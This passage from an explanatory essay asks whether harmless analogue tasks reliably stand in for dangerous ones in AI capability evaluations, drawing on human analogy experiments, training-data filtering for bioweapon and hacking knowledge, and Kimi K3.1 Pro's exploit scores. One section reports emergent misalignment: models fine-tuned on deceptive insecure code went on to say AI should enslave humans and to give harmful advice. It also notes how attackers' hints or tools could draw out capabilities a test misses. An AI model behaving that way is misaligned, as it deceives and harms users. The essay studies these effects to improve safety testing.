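This is a test of near transfer, since the game is the same except for one rule. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested farther transfer by training a model with 14 billion parameters on mathematics by both methods and testing it on other subjects. The version trained by reinforcement learning generalised well, while the version trained on demonstrations often lost general abilities. Training on demonstrations also changed the model's internal activity and choice of words more than reinforcement learning did. One reason may be that demonstrations are somebody else's text,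 so the model has to imitate their style as well as their reasoning, whereas reinforcement learning works on the model's own attempts.

The two groups agree that mathematics training can damage other abilities, but disagree about how well reinforcement learning avoids this. One difference is the starting model. Hu and colleagues' main runs began with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that its developer had already fine-tuned on written-out reasoning. Size alone seems unlikely to explain the disagreement, since Hu and colleagues found that larger models generalised no better than smaller ones in the families they compared. The Llama run suggests that the starting model matters, but we can't tell from one exception which of its properties is responsible.

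The word "unseen" is also misleading, because all of these models were pre-trained on text about law and medicine before their reinforcement learning on mathematics. Those domains were absent only from the last stage of training. The experiments are therefore more like a few weeks of brain training for an educated adult than like years of schooling.

Developers have since made the last stage much broader. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes reinforcement learning across "hundreds of downstream domains" and reports consistent gains in all of them. These gains are not evidence of transfer, because the model practised in the domains where it improved. But they limit what can be inferred from *Breaking Barriers* about current models. Even if skill hardly spreads from one domain to another, a model trained in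 hundreds of domains may have practised something close to the target task.

### Leaving the dangerous material out

Researchers can also test for transfer by removing material on a skill from the training data and checking whether the model acquires the skill anyway. If a model trained without material on hacking can still hack, it must have acquired the ability from other material. Psychologists can't do this properly with people, because they would have to control everything a person had ever read.

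In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. One was trained on unfiltered text, and the others on text filtered to remove documents that might teach something relevant to biological weapons. A program first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. The strictest version of the filter removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the documents used in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a second program checked the flagged documents in the final stage of training and restored those it classified as harmless.

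The test was itself an analogue, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gave 46 per cent correct, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. They therefore discarded the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which they never showed the model the options together, but measured the probability it assigned to each answer separately.

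The filtered models scored no better than chance on this harder version. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology, but everything else they had learned did not let them work out the missing facts. This is to be expected for facts such as which mutations appeared in a particular experiment, because a model that has not read about the experiment cannot deduce its result from general principles.

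O'Brien and colleagues then wrote 1,000 new questions based on the summaries of biology papers. The filtered models did well when they were given the relevant summary. The filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read a technical passage and use it. A test without reference material would not have shown this, which is the objection Bransford and Schwartz raised to sequestered tests of people. How much this ability matters in practice depends on where the information comes from. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model can find a dangerous fact through an ordinary search tool, a person could use the same tool without the model.

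Another of their experiments shows that a score can rise without any gain in knowledge, which in an analogue test would be a false alarm. They rewrote biology documents to make the contents false, hoping to teach the models misinformation, but training on these documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The documents can't have taught the models true facts, at least if the rewriting was done properly. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that text resembling biology helped the models exploit patterns in the questions.

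### Kimi's hacking score

Moonshot's experiment had a very different result. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and reinforcement-learning tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but kept general programming. It wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". For comparison, it also trained a similar version without removing this data.

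*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. The version without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released model solved 81 per cent. Their predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 per cent. K3 also scored low when the British and American government institutes for AI testing tried it on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a given weakness into a complete attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 for leading American models.

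The version without the cuts was 57 points ahead of K3, and the released model was 48 points ahead. If Moonshot's filter caught most of the relevant material, then training on other things, mainly programming, greatly improved the model's hacking. That is much more transfer than Hu and colleagues found between mathematics and law, though programming and hacking are also much more alike than those two subjects.

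The 9.5-point difference may understate the effect of the cuts, since the share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. When a model solves nearly every task, even a serious loss of skill can look small in percentage points. A harder set of tasks might have shown a larger difference between the two versions.

### Facts and assembled skills

Filtering worked well for biology but poorly for hacking. One explanation is that hacking combines general abilities: reading code, working out what a program will do with strange input, and trying things until one works. Ordinary programming teaches all of these, so a model would still learn them after developers removed material on hacking. The biology questions asked for specialised facts that appear in few documents and that nobody can derive from the rest of science, so removing those documents would remove the knowledge.

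*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives some support for this, based on Moonshot's account. Nobody had set out to train the model to hack. Its hacking ability rose steadily as the company did more work after pre-training, and Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general text and security tasks mixed into the reinforcement learning. But removing those two sources lowered performance by only 9.5 points, and the drop should have been far larger if they were the whole cause.

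The explanation is plausible, but the two experiments differ in so many ways that they cannot confirm it.

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|
| Size of model | 6.9 billion parameters | Nearly 3 trillion parameters |
| When the material was left out | From the beginning of training | In later training, on top of the existing K3 |
| What the test asked for | Facts, without reference material | Working attacks, with the program's source code and a hint |
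| Attempts | One answer per question | Up to three per task |
| Result of removal | Chance level | 81 per cent, down from 90.5 |

The most serious difference is probably timing. Kimi K3.1 Pro started as K3, which had already been pre-trained, and Moonshot's cuts apparently applied only to later stages. The model may therefore have already learned a good deal about security, and the additional training may have taught it to use that knowledge over long tasks. In that case, transfer from programming would explain less of the 48-point rise over K3 than it seems to. O'Brien and colleagues' models were never trained on the missing documents at any stage.

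The tests differ almost as much. Moonshot's test gave the model the source code of the program to attack, so it is more like the biology questions that came with a summary than the ones that didn't. The filtered biology models also did well when given a summary. Perhaps biology and hacking hardly differ in this respect, and the results depend on whether the test supplies the facts.

Hacking material is also harder to define. A lesson on why a program crashes when somebody types in too long a name is useful both to the programmer who wants to fix the fault and to the attacker who wants to exploit it. Moonshot could hardly filter out all such lessons and still have a good programming model. Because hacking skill is built from general parts like these, it may be impossible to remove the dangerous material without removing much of the useful material too.

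A fairer comparison would use two models of the same size, filter one subject out of each model's training data from the start, and test both models on facts and practical work. If a model trained without the hazardous documents could still help a novice find out why a routine laboratory procedure had failed, practical biology would look more like hacking than the multiple-choice results suggest. O'Brien and colleagues tested only question-answering, with models not trained to hold a conversation or use tools.

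Later training can restore some of what filtering removed, but filtered models resisted this much better than models whose developers had tried to suppress the same knowledge after pre-training. Suppressed knowledge often comes back quickly, so a low score after suppression is poor evidence that the knowledge is gone. A low score after filtering is better evidence, as long as nobody trains the model further or gives it the missing information.

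### When narrow training spreads widely

The experiments so far mostly concern skill and knowledge. Training can also change a model's *disposition*, meaning what it tends to do with its abilities, and very narrow training has had surprisingly broad effects on disposition.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which a user asked for coding help and received code with a hidden security flaw. The examples contained nothing about ethics or politics. The researchers then asked the model unrelated questions, such as what it thought about humans and AI. In about a fifth of its answers to a selected set of questions, it said, for example, that AI should enslave humans, or it offered harmful advice. The original model never did so on those questions.

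Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user requested it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer-security class. The programming lesson was the same in both insecure-code conditions, so the broad change depended on whether the examples showed an assistant deceiving its user, not on learning to write bad code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by training models on subtly wrong advice about topics such as health and car maintenance. They found that a pattern of internal activity associated with morally questionable characters became stronger in the misaligned models. A few hundred harmless training examples were enough to restore good behaviour. One interpretation is that the model had already learned to imitate many kinds of characters,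 good and bad, in pre-training, and fine-tuning only made one of the bad ones more likely to appear.

However, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment spread unevenly across questions, and that the model's internal activity before the narrow training could help predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. This also suggests that earlier training helps determine where the effects of new training appear.

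None of this shows that a dangerous skill has transferred. GPT-4o could already write about AI enslaving people, and the fine-tuning changed only how readily it did so. The distinction between having a skill and being inclined to use it also matters when developers filter training data. O'Brien and colleagues discuss other experiments in which developers removed toxic text from the data, which sometimes made models easier to provoke into bad behaviour. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a few documents, but not for general tendencies, which a model can pick up almost anywhere.

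A few thousand training examples about computer code can change a model's answers about human rights, a much broader effect than a few weeks of brain training has in people. A tester who judges the distance between tasks by how different they look to a person would not have expected this. If a developer fine-tunes a model after its safety tests, even for a narrow purpose, repeating only the tests that resemble the new training could miss the most important change.

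## Testing people on the same problem in different guises

Psychologists measure how much a problem's appearance matters by writing versions with the same structure but different surface features and comparing how well people do on each. If only structure mattered, people would do equally well on every version, and anyone who had learned to solve one could solve the others.

Experimenters use such problems in two ways. In a transfer experiment, a person sees one version with its solution and then attempts another. In a difficulty comparison, the experimenter gives the versions to people who have not seen any of the solutions and compares the results. An analogue test is closer to a difficulty comparison, because the tester wants a score on the harmless version to stand in for a score on the dangerous one. Transfer experiments are also useful, because they help explain why people fail at problems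 they have the knowledge to solve.

### The tumour and the fortress

The best-known experiments use the *radiation problem*, devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour and the doctor cannot operate. A certain ray could destroy the tumour, but at the necessary strength it would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path. Weaker rays harm neither the tissue nor the tumour. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

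In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) first gave people a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all are mined. The mines explode under a large force but not a small group. The general divides the army and sends a small group down each road so that they all arrive together.

| What participants had | Share who proposed converging rays |
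|---|---|
| No story | 8% of 50 people |
| The story, memorised along with two irrelevant ones | 20% of 15 |
| The story, memorised on its own | 41% of 17 |
| The story in front of them, and a hint to use it | 76% of 47 |
| The story, memorised along with two irrelevant ones, and a hint | 92% of 12 |

In the last row, the experimenters hinted only that one of the earlier stories might help, without saying which story or how. Without the hint, people remembered the fortress story just as well, but few of them used it. Even the 20 per cent may be too high, since two of the three successful people gave incomplete solutions and said they had not thought of using the stories. Bauernschmidt later repeated the experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and also found that the hint helped.

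People often missed the connection even when they were already working on the problem. Gick and Holyoak had 20 people attempt the radiation problem, read and recall the fortress story, and then return to the problem. Two solved it before they saw the story, and only seven more solved it afterwards without a hint.

Another of their experiments was close to an analogue test. They left out the general's solution and asked 45 people to work out how to capture the fortress. The same people then attempted the radiation problem, with a hint to use their earlier ideas.

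| | Solved the radiation problem | Did not solve it |
|---|---|---|
| Thought of dividing the army | 9 | 13 |
| Did not think of it | 3 | 20 |

Of the people who solved the fortress problem, 41 per cent also solved the tumour problem, compared with 13 per cent of those who failed the fortress problem. But most of those who solved the fortress problem still failed the tumour problem. If the fortress problem had been a harmless analogue for a dangerous target task, it would have missed the three people who solved only the tumour problem, a quarter of all those who could do the target task. The numbers are small, and working on the fortress problem probably helped some people with the tumour problem, so the table mixes training transfer with predictive carry-over.

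Gick and Holyoak point out that the two problems do not match perfectly. The mines would destroy the army, whereas the rays would destroy the tissue, and the medical problem has no equivalent of the roads. In another version of the story, the general divides the army to put on a parade that the whole country can see. He uses the same solution for a different reason, and only 49 per cent of people who read this version solved the radiation problem, even with a hint.

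### Noticing, mapping and adapting

To use an old solution on a new problem, a person has to *notice* that the old problem is relevant, *map* its parts onto those of the new one (the army onto the rays, for example), and *adapt* the solution to fit. An army can split up, for instance, but a doctor may need several ray machines.

Novick and Holyoak (1991), in *Mathematical Problem Solving by Analogy*, separated these steps by giving students hints that did more and more of the work for them. The students first studied a solved problem about arranging plants in a garden. They then had to find the number of people in a marching band, which has between 45 and 200 members. Rows of 12, 8 or 3 leave one person over, and rows of 5 leave nobody over. The method from the garden problem is to find the smallest number that 12, 8 and 3 all divide, which is 24, and add 1 to each of its multiples:

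25, 49, 73, 97, 121, 145, 169, 193.

The only one in the right range that 5 divides is 145.

| Hint | Students who successfully used the method |
|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| The garden problem is similar | 35% |
| The same, plus how the situations correspond (band members are like plants) | 37% |
| The same as the 35% group, plus how the numbers correspond (12, 8 and 3 are like 10, 4 and 5) | 50% |

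Students given the number hint did not have to do the noticing or the important part of the mapping, yet half of them still failed to adapt the method fully. Forgetting is probably not the reason, because in a pilot study 9 of 11 people who had never managed to use the method could still recall it. The groups had only 16 to 20 students each, so the individual percentages are rough, but the overall rise was larger than chance would explain.

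In another experiment, students with higher mathematics scores were better at transferring the method, but scores on a general test of analogical reasoning did not predict success. Adapting a solution seems to require knowledge of the subject as well as an ability to spot parallels.

About 60 per cent of students solved the band problem, with no reliable difference between the groups, because those who did not use the garden method had time to find the number in slower ways. Novick and Holyoak could detect transfer and the effect of the hints only by examining the students' working as well as their answers.

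### Why comparing two examples helps

Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, tried to make a single story more useful by having people summarise it, or by adding a statement of the principle or a diagram. These changes helped little. It helped more to give people a second story, in which a fire chief puts out a blaze by having a circle of people throw many buckets of water at once.

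Somebody who reads only about the general may remember the solution as a military tactic. Comparing the general with the fire chief makes it easier to see that in both stories many small forces converge on one point. Psychologists call such an abstract pattern a *schema*. According to Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), comparing examples is the best-established way to get people to transfer a structure to new problems.

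Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, tested whether people need to compare the two stories or can benefit just from reading them. They gave both stories to two groups of 19 people and asked one group to describe how the stories were alike. Before any hint, 47 per cent of the group that compared the stories solved the radiation problem, against 16 per cent of the other group. After a hint, the totals were 68 and 74 per cent respectively. Comparing the stories therefore helped people notice that they were relevant, but made little difference to whether people could use them.

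This advantage disappeared when the experimenters changed the setting. After half an hour on an unrelated questionnaire, only about 10 per cent of people solved the problem without a hint, whether or not they had compared the stories. That is roughly the success rate of people who read no story. Waiting a week made little further difference, so Catrambone and Holyoak think the main obstacle was the change of setting, not the delay. With a hint, 65 per cent succeeded after half an hour and 42 per cent after a week.

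In Catrambone and Holyoak's last experiment, 23 people studied three examples and answered detailed questions about what the examples had in common. A week later, 74 per cent of them solved the radiation problem without a hint. The researchers had reworded the problem to mention that the rays must reach the tumour all at once. In an earlier experiment, 53 per cent of people with similar preparation solved the reworded problem, but only 18 per cent solved the original. Each group had fewer than 20 people, so the size of this difference is uncertain. Still, a small change in wording may have made a difficult problem fairly easy for people who already had the relevant knowledge.

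### Discs, globes and monsters

Two problems are *isomorphs* if every position and legal move in one has an exact counterpart in the other. Isomorphs are better than the fortress and tumour problems for comparing how hard problems are, because any difference in difficulty must come from how the experimenter presents the problem.

Many of these experiments use the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs of different sizes between three pegs. In the 1970s, John Hayes and Herbert Simon wrote versions of it about three monsters holding crystal globes. The monsters pass the globes to one another in the Move version, while in the Change version each monster can change the size of its own globe.

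| Tower of Hanoi | Monster Move | Monster Change |
|---|---|---|
| Peg | Monster | Size of globe |
| Disc | Globe | Monster |
| Only the smallest disc on a peg can move | Only the largest globe a monster holds can move | If several globes are the same size, only the largest monster's globe can change |
| A disc cannot go onto a peg with a smaller disc | A globe cannot go to a monster holding a larger one | A globe cannot change to the size of a larger monster's globe |

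People took about twice as long to solve the Change version as the Move version. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon (1985) tested a wider range of versions, and people took up to 16 times as long to solve the hardest as the easiest, the ordinary puzzle with discs and pegs.

In *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty*, Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991) attribute the differences to the limits of working memory. To check a move in the Change version, a person has to imagine the globe at its new size and compare it with another globe. In the Move version, the globes stay the same size, so there is less to imagine. The rules of the Change version are also harder to remember. In their computer model of human solvers, working memory holds about five items, and one rule of the Change version initially takes up four or five of them.

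The way people solved the puzzles supports this explanation. At first they made slow moves that brought them no closer to the goal, and the harder versions mainly prolonged this first stage. Once people knew the rules well enough to plan two moves ahead, they finished quickly, in about the same time in every version.

Tools can reduce the difference between versions. In the experiment in *Thinking With a Mouse*, people who could move things on a computer screen solved a Change version in half the time that others took with pencil and paper. So the versions people find hardest may not be the hardest for a language model, which has different limits on what it can keep track of.

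Practice on one isomorph does not immediately help with another. In *A Study of Transfer Between Isomorphs of the Tower of Hanoi Problem* (2000), people who had solved a Move problem did no better on their first attempt at a Change problem, but a benefit appeared by the third. Perkins and Salomon note that people usually fail to see that two such puzzles are related, but can apply what they learned from one to the other if somebody points out the relationship.

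### From algebra to physics, but rarely back

Isomorphs also occur in school subjects. Suppose that somebody saves £10 in the first month and increases the amount by the same sum each month, reaching £30 in the tenth. The total is

number of months × (first amount + last amount) ÷ 2 = 10 × (10 + 30) ÷ 2 = £200.

A car that accelerates steadily from 10 to 30 metres per second over 10 seconds travels

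time × (starting speed + final speed) ÷ 2 = 10 × (10 + 30) ÷ 2 = 200 metres.

In *Interdomain Transfer Between Isomorphic Topics in Algebra and Physics*, Bassok and Holyoak (1989) taught students a topic in one subject and then gave them problems from a topic with the same structure in the other. Students who had learned the algebra used its formulas on 72 per cent of the physics problems, while students without the algebra training never did. Students who had learned the physics showed almost no transfer to algebra.

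The likely reason is how the subjects are usually taught. Algebra students apply the same formula to savings, rows of seats and many other things, so they learn that a problem's story does not matter. Physics students learn the formula as a fact about moving objects and have little reason to try it on savings. Fu and colleagues found similar asymmetries in memory exercises, and Hu and colleagues found them in experiments with language models, though perhaps for different reasons.

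### Drinking ages and coconuts

A familiar setting can make a problem much easier. In the *selection task*, which the British psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966, a person sees four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. The person must decide which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Usually only about one person in ten gets this right. Many choose the 4, although nothing on the back of it could break the rule.

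Richard Griggs and James Cox (1982) gave students in Florida a version in which a police officer checks that anyone drinking beer is over 19. The four cards showed a person drinking beer, a person drinking cola, a 22-year-old and a 16-year-old. About three-quarters correctly chose the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. None of the students solved the version with letters and numbers.

Familiarity depends on the person. In an earlier study, British participants did well with a rule about postage on sealed envelopes, which resembled a real postal rule. Griggs and Cox's American students, who had no experience of such a rule, did poorly with it. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak (1985) found that explaining the rule's purpose helped people who had never come across it. Understanding the purpose may therefore be enough, even without personal experience of the rule.

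However, the versions may differ in more than their surface features. With the letters and numbers, the person tests whether a rule is true, while in the bar, the rule is already in force and the person looks for people who break it. Some psychologists regard these as different reasoning problems, even though the correct choices correspond. If they are right, part of the improvement comes from a change in the problem's structure.

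Terezinha Carraher, David Carraher and Analúcia Schliemann (1985) studied five children aged 9 to 15 who sold goods on the streets of Recife, Brazil. The researchers posed as customers and asked, for example, for the price of ten coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each. Later they gave each child a formal test based on the problems that child had already solved at the stall. The children got 98 per cent of the street problems right, but on the formal test they got 74 per cent of the word problems right and only 37 per cent of the sums given without any context.

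The children also used different methods. At the stall, they usually combined convenient amounts in their heads, for instance by starting with the known price of three coconuts. On the formal test, they tried the written procedures they had learned at school and often mixed up the steps. One child correctly charged 140 cruzeiros for four coconuts at 35 each, but gave 200 as the answer to 35 × 4.

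Five children are too few for the exact percentages to mean much, and all of them did the street problems first. But their errors on the bare sums are still informative, because they had already solved very similar problems. A teacher who saw only the bare sums would have concluded that they could hardly multiply.

### Choosing a harmless version

A designer therefore cannot assume that an analogue task is as difficult as its target just because the two have the same structure. Scores on the analogue may be too high if it is more familiar than the target, as the drinking rule is more familiar than the lettered cards, or too low if it is stranger or more formal, like the sums on paper. Inventing names for organisms or software so that the task reveals nothing dangerous could accidentally make it harder in this way.

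As a precaution, testers can write several harmless versions of the same task. If scores vary widely between them, surface features matter, and testers have little reason to trust any single version as a guide to the target task. But similar scores would not prove that the target is equally difficult, because all the harmless versions may leave out the same hazard-specific knowledge.

The experiments with people are a limited guide to how large these effects would be. Most had only 10 to 20 students per group and used puzzles that take a few minutes. Gick and Holyoak caution that they used only one target problem and a small set of stories, and that problems with many steps may work differently. Laboratory work or an attack on a computer network can take days or weeks, so somebody who misses a useful parallel at first has many more chances to notice it.

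The hints are more directly relevant to safety tests. Most of the people who failed the radiation problem without a hint already had the knowledge they needed, and a single sentence got them to use it. Someone who wants to misuse a model could supply a similar hint, for example by naming a published method and asking the model to adapt it. If a tester gives no hints, a low score may mean only that the model did not apply relevant knowledge it has. Failure is stronger evidence of inability if the tester has already named the right method and explained how it corresponds to the new task.

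## Testing language models on the same problem in different guises

Language models can also fail to use a solution they have just read. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave the radiation problem to a 2022 version of OpenAI's GPT-3. Given only the problem, the model proposed injecting a radiation source into the tumour. After reading the fortress story, it proposed converging rays and could explain which parts of the story matched which parts of the problem. When the researchers added two irrelevant stories, it proposed the injection again, but a hint to consider the earlier stories led it to the correct solution. Gick and Holyoak's human participants had shown the same pattern. Webb and colleagues call this a preliminary, qualitative test and report no success rates.

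GPT-3 failed differently on a problem psychologists devised for children. The task was to move gumballs into an out-of-reach bowl, using objects such as a cardboard tube and a walking cane. The model first read a story about a genie moving jewels between two bottles. When asked, it could list how the story corresponded to the problem, but it could not adapt the solution. Its plans for moving the gumballs made no mechanical sense, and a hint about the likeness did not help. Webb and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's poor grasp of physical objects.

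### Strange alphabets and moved blanks

Webb and colleagues also used letter puzzles. If *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, what should *i j k l* change to? Most people answer *i j k m*, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. GPT-3 did better on a set of these puzzles than 57 university students on average. Hodel and West objected in their *Response* (2023) that the methods could not show whether the model was really reasoning about something new. When they shuffled the alphabet, GPT-3 did much worse than people on nearly every type of puzzle.

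*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) compared 263 people with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on analogy puzzles. Some puzzles used the ordinary alphabet, some used an alphabet with up to 20 letters rearranged, and some used an alphabet of symbols. On the simplest puzzles, people got 75 per cent right overall and GPT-4 got 45 per cent. People did about as well with the strange alphabets as with the ordinary one, while the models did worse, especially with symbols. On the most complicated puzzles, both people and models did poorly with every alphabet.

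The same researchers altered a puzzle in which the solver finds the pattern in a three-by-three grid of digits and fills in the missing cell. In one variant they moved the blank from its usual place at the bottom right, and in another they replaced the digits with symbols.

| | Original | Blank moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 77% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 48% | 79% |
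| GPT-4 | 81% | 48% | 79% |

The symbols made almost no difference, but moving the blank took both models from well above the human average to far below it. Somebody looking at the puzzles would probably have expected the symbols to cause more trouble. One possible reason for the result is that a language model produces text in order. In the original puzzle the answer is what comes next, but when the blank is in the middle, the model also has to use what follows it.

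GPT-4 was also sensitive to the order of the answers. It was asked which of two stories was the better analogy to a third, and it was right on all 18 problems when the correct story came first but on only 13 when it came second. People scored 78 per cent in either order.

In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024), Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues compared 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models. All three groups attempted five easy letter puzzles in the Latin alphabet, then the same five in Greek letters and in a made-up list of symbols.

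| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

All four models roughly matched or beat the children on problems in the Latin alphabet but scored worse than them on problems with symbols. A tester who had only the symbol scores would have badly underestimated how well GPT-4o could do with Latin letters.

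*Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a review, attributes failures like these to trouble retrieving a known pattern, abstracting it, and using it to describe the new problem. Claude 3.5 could name the next or previous symbol about as well in all three alphabets, yet its analogy scores fell, so trouble reading the new alphabet does not fully explain the failures. The models could also apply a rule such as "double the last symbol" in any alphabet. They had trouble with rules that depend on the order of the alphabet, particularly stepping backwards or moving two places.

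### Counting, code and room to work

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that a shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy. They argued that a solver has to work out each letter's position in the new list, and that models of the time were bad at counting. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it wrote programs that converted letters to positions without being told to, and its scores rose to about the human level.

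Lewis and Mitchell disagree that the puzzles require counting, because a solver only has to understand what "next" means in the alphabet provided. They also point out that the code helped less with puzzles about sorting a string or repairing a sequence.

Another weakness of the comparison is that Webb and colleagues told the ordinary GPT-4 to give only its answer, while the version with code could reason at length first. Either the code or the extra reasoning could have closed the gap. The other experiments restricted the models similarly. Stevenson and colleagues allowed at most ten tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer, and Lewis and Mitchell deliberately used simple prompts that did not ask for step-by-step reasoning.

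It matters in psychology whether a model solves the puzzle as a person would, but it matters much less in a safety test, because an attacker would be happy with an answer obtained by running code. GPT-4 appeared unable to do these puzzles at a human level until the researchers gave it a tool and room to work, so its earlier scores would have been weak evidence that it couldn't do them.

### Common and uncommon rules

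Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rules of 11 familiar tasks. They asked models to add in other number bases, to judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and to work in a version of the programming language Python that counts from one instead of zero. In base 9, for example, a column carries when it reaches nine, so

27 + 15 = 42 in base 10, but 27 + 15 = 43 in base 9.

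The procedure is otherwise the same. Early-2023 versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 did consistently worse under the altered rules, though usually better than chance. GPT-4 generally passed simple checks that it had understood the new rule. Showing it up to 16 worked examples of addition narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers often use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closest to the ordinary base 10. Similarly, GPT-4 did best with the altered guitar tuning that guitarists use most. So the models' scores depended partly on how common a variant was. In some tasks, they also depended on how close the variant was to the original. With the less common tunings, for example, scores generally fell as the tuning moved further from the standard one.

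Models that did well under the ordinary rules still usually did well under the altered ones, and problems that were harder in one version were usually harder in the other. Wu and colleagues therefore defend ordinary benchmarks as a guide to performance under unfamiliar conditions. But in a task about compass directions, GPT-4 scored highest with the normal directions and lost the most when they changed, while PaLM-2 started lower and lost less. As with the people who had practised a memory puzzle, scores can also rank models correctly but mislead a tester about how well each would do the target task.

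Wu and colleagues suggest that people given enough time could adapt to the new rules, which is plausible for base 9. But they did not test people, so their experiment doesn't show how much human performance would drop.

### False premises

A *content effect* occurs when the subject matter of an argument changes how well people judge its logic. "All fish live in trees; salmon are fish; so salmon live in trees" is valid because the conclusion follows from the premises, but people are more likely to misjudge it than a valid argument with a true conclusion. Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues reported in 2022 that language models showed similar effects.

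Wu and colleagues also found these effects, using logic problems with mostly realistic premises. They asked each model to judge which premises and conclusions were true, then checked whether these judgments predicted its mistakes. The models reasoned more accurately when more of the premises were true, and when the right answer agreed with their judgment of the conclusion. They apparently based their answers partly on whether the conclusion sounded true.

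An analogue task with an invented organism or an imaginary network protocol may contradict what a model has learned about real ones. If the model relies on the real facts, it will make mistakes on the analogue that it would not make on the target task.

Newer models still have difficulty with imaginary premises in at least one setting. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) scores long, open-ended answers to questions about what would follow if some fact were different. GPT-5.5 came first with 64.62, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.11. These scores also depend on how well a model traces many consequences in a long answer, so they don't measure the size of a content effect.

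### Harder tests for newer models

No one appears to have published reruns of the shuffled alphabets or the base-9 sums on the strongest models of 2026. A model that can run code can add in base 9 with a line or two of Python, so such models almost certainly no longer fail the sums when the tester allows tools. Instead of rerunning the old tests, researchers have written harder ones, which make it difficult to tell whether a model fails because a task is unfamiliar or because it is hard.

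Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?*, tested two models trained to reason step by step on pattern puzzles translated into text. On an altered set of puzzles, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 86.6 to 17.0 per cent, close to guessing, even though it wrote 3.4 times as much reasoning. DeepSeek R1 fell from 80.6 to 23.2 per cent. But the altered puzzles were harder as well as unfamiliar, because they were longer, used a wider range of values and included simulated uncertainty about what the solver was seeing.

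*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave models the same 80 problems in different programming languages. The best models solved all of them in Python. The other five languages were invented mostly as jokes or curiosities. One has only eight commands, and another requires every program to take the form of a play. Even with the full documentation, models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved between 0 and 11 per cent of the problems in these languages. Three worked examples raised scores by less than one percentage point on average. Letting a model see its errors and try again up to five times helped in some languages, but the best result was still 11.2 per cent.

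These languages are extremely rare in public code. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, Python has at least 340 times as many repositories as any of the five. But their inventors also made them awkward on purpose, as Sharma and Chopra acknowledge. A good Python programmer with only the manual would presumably struggle too. The experiment shows that success in one language does not guarantee success in another, but it does not show how much of the drop comes from the languages' rarity rather than their awkwardness.

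A few months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) tested *coding agents*, models that can write files and run programs as they work, on the same problems in four of the languages. The agents adapted by metaprogramming, which means writing a program that produces or manipulates another program. An agent can, for example, solve the problem in a language it knows well and write a script that produces the solution in the unfamiliar language. GPT-4 did something similar when it turned strange letters into numbers. An unfamiliar format hinders a model much less if the model can convert it into a familiar one, and an attacker would normally give the model the tools to do so.

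### Levers and doors

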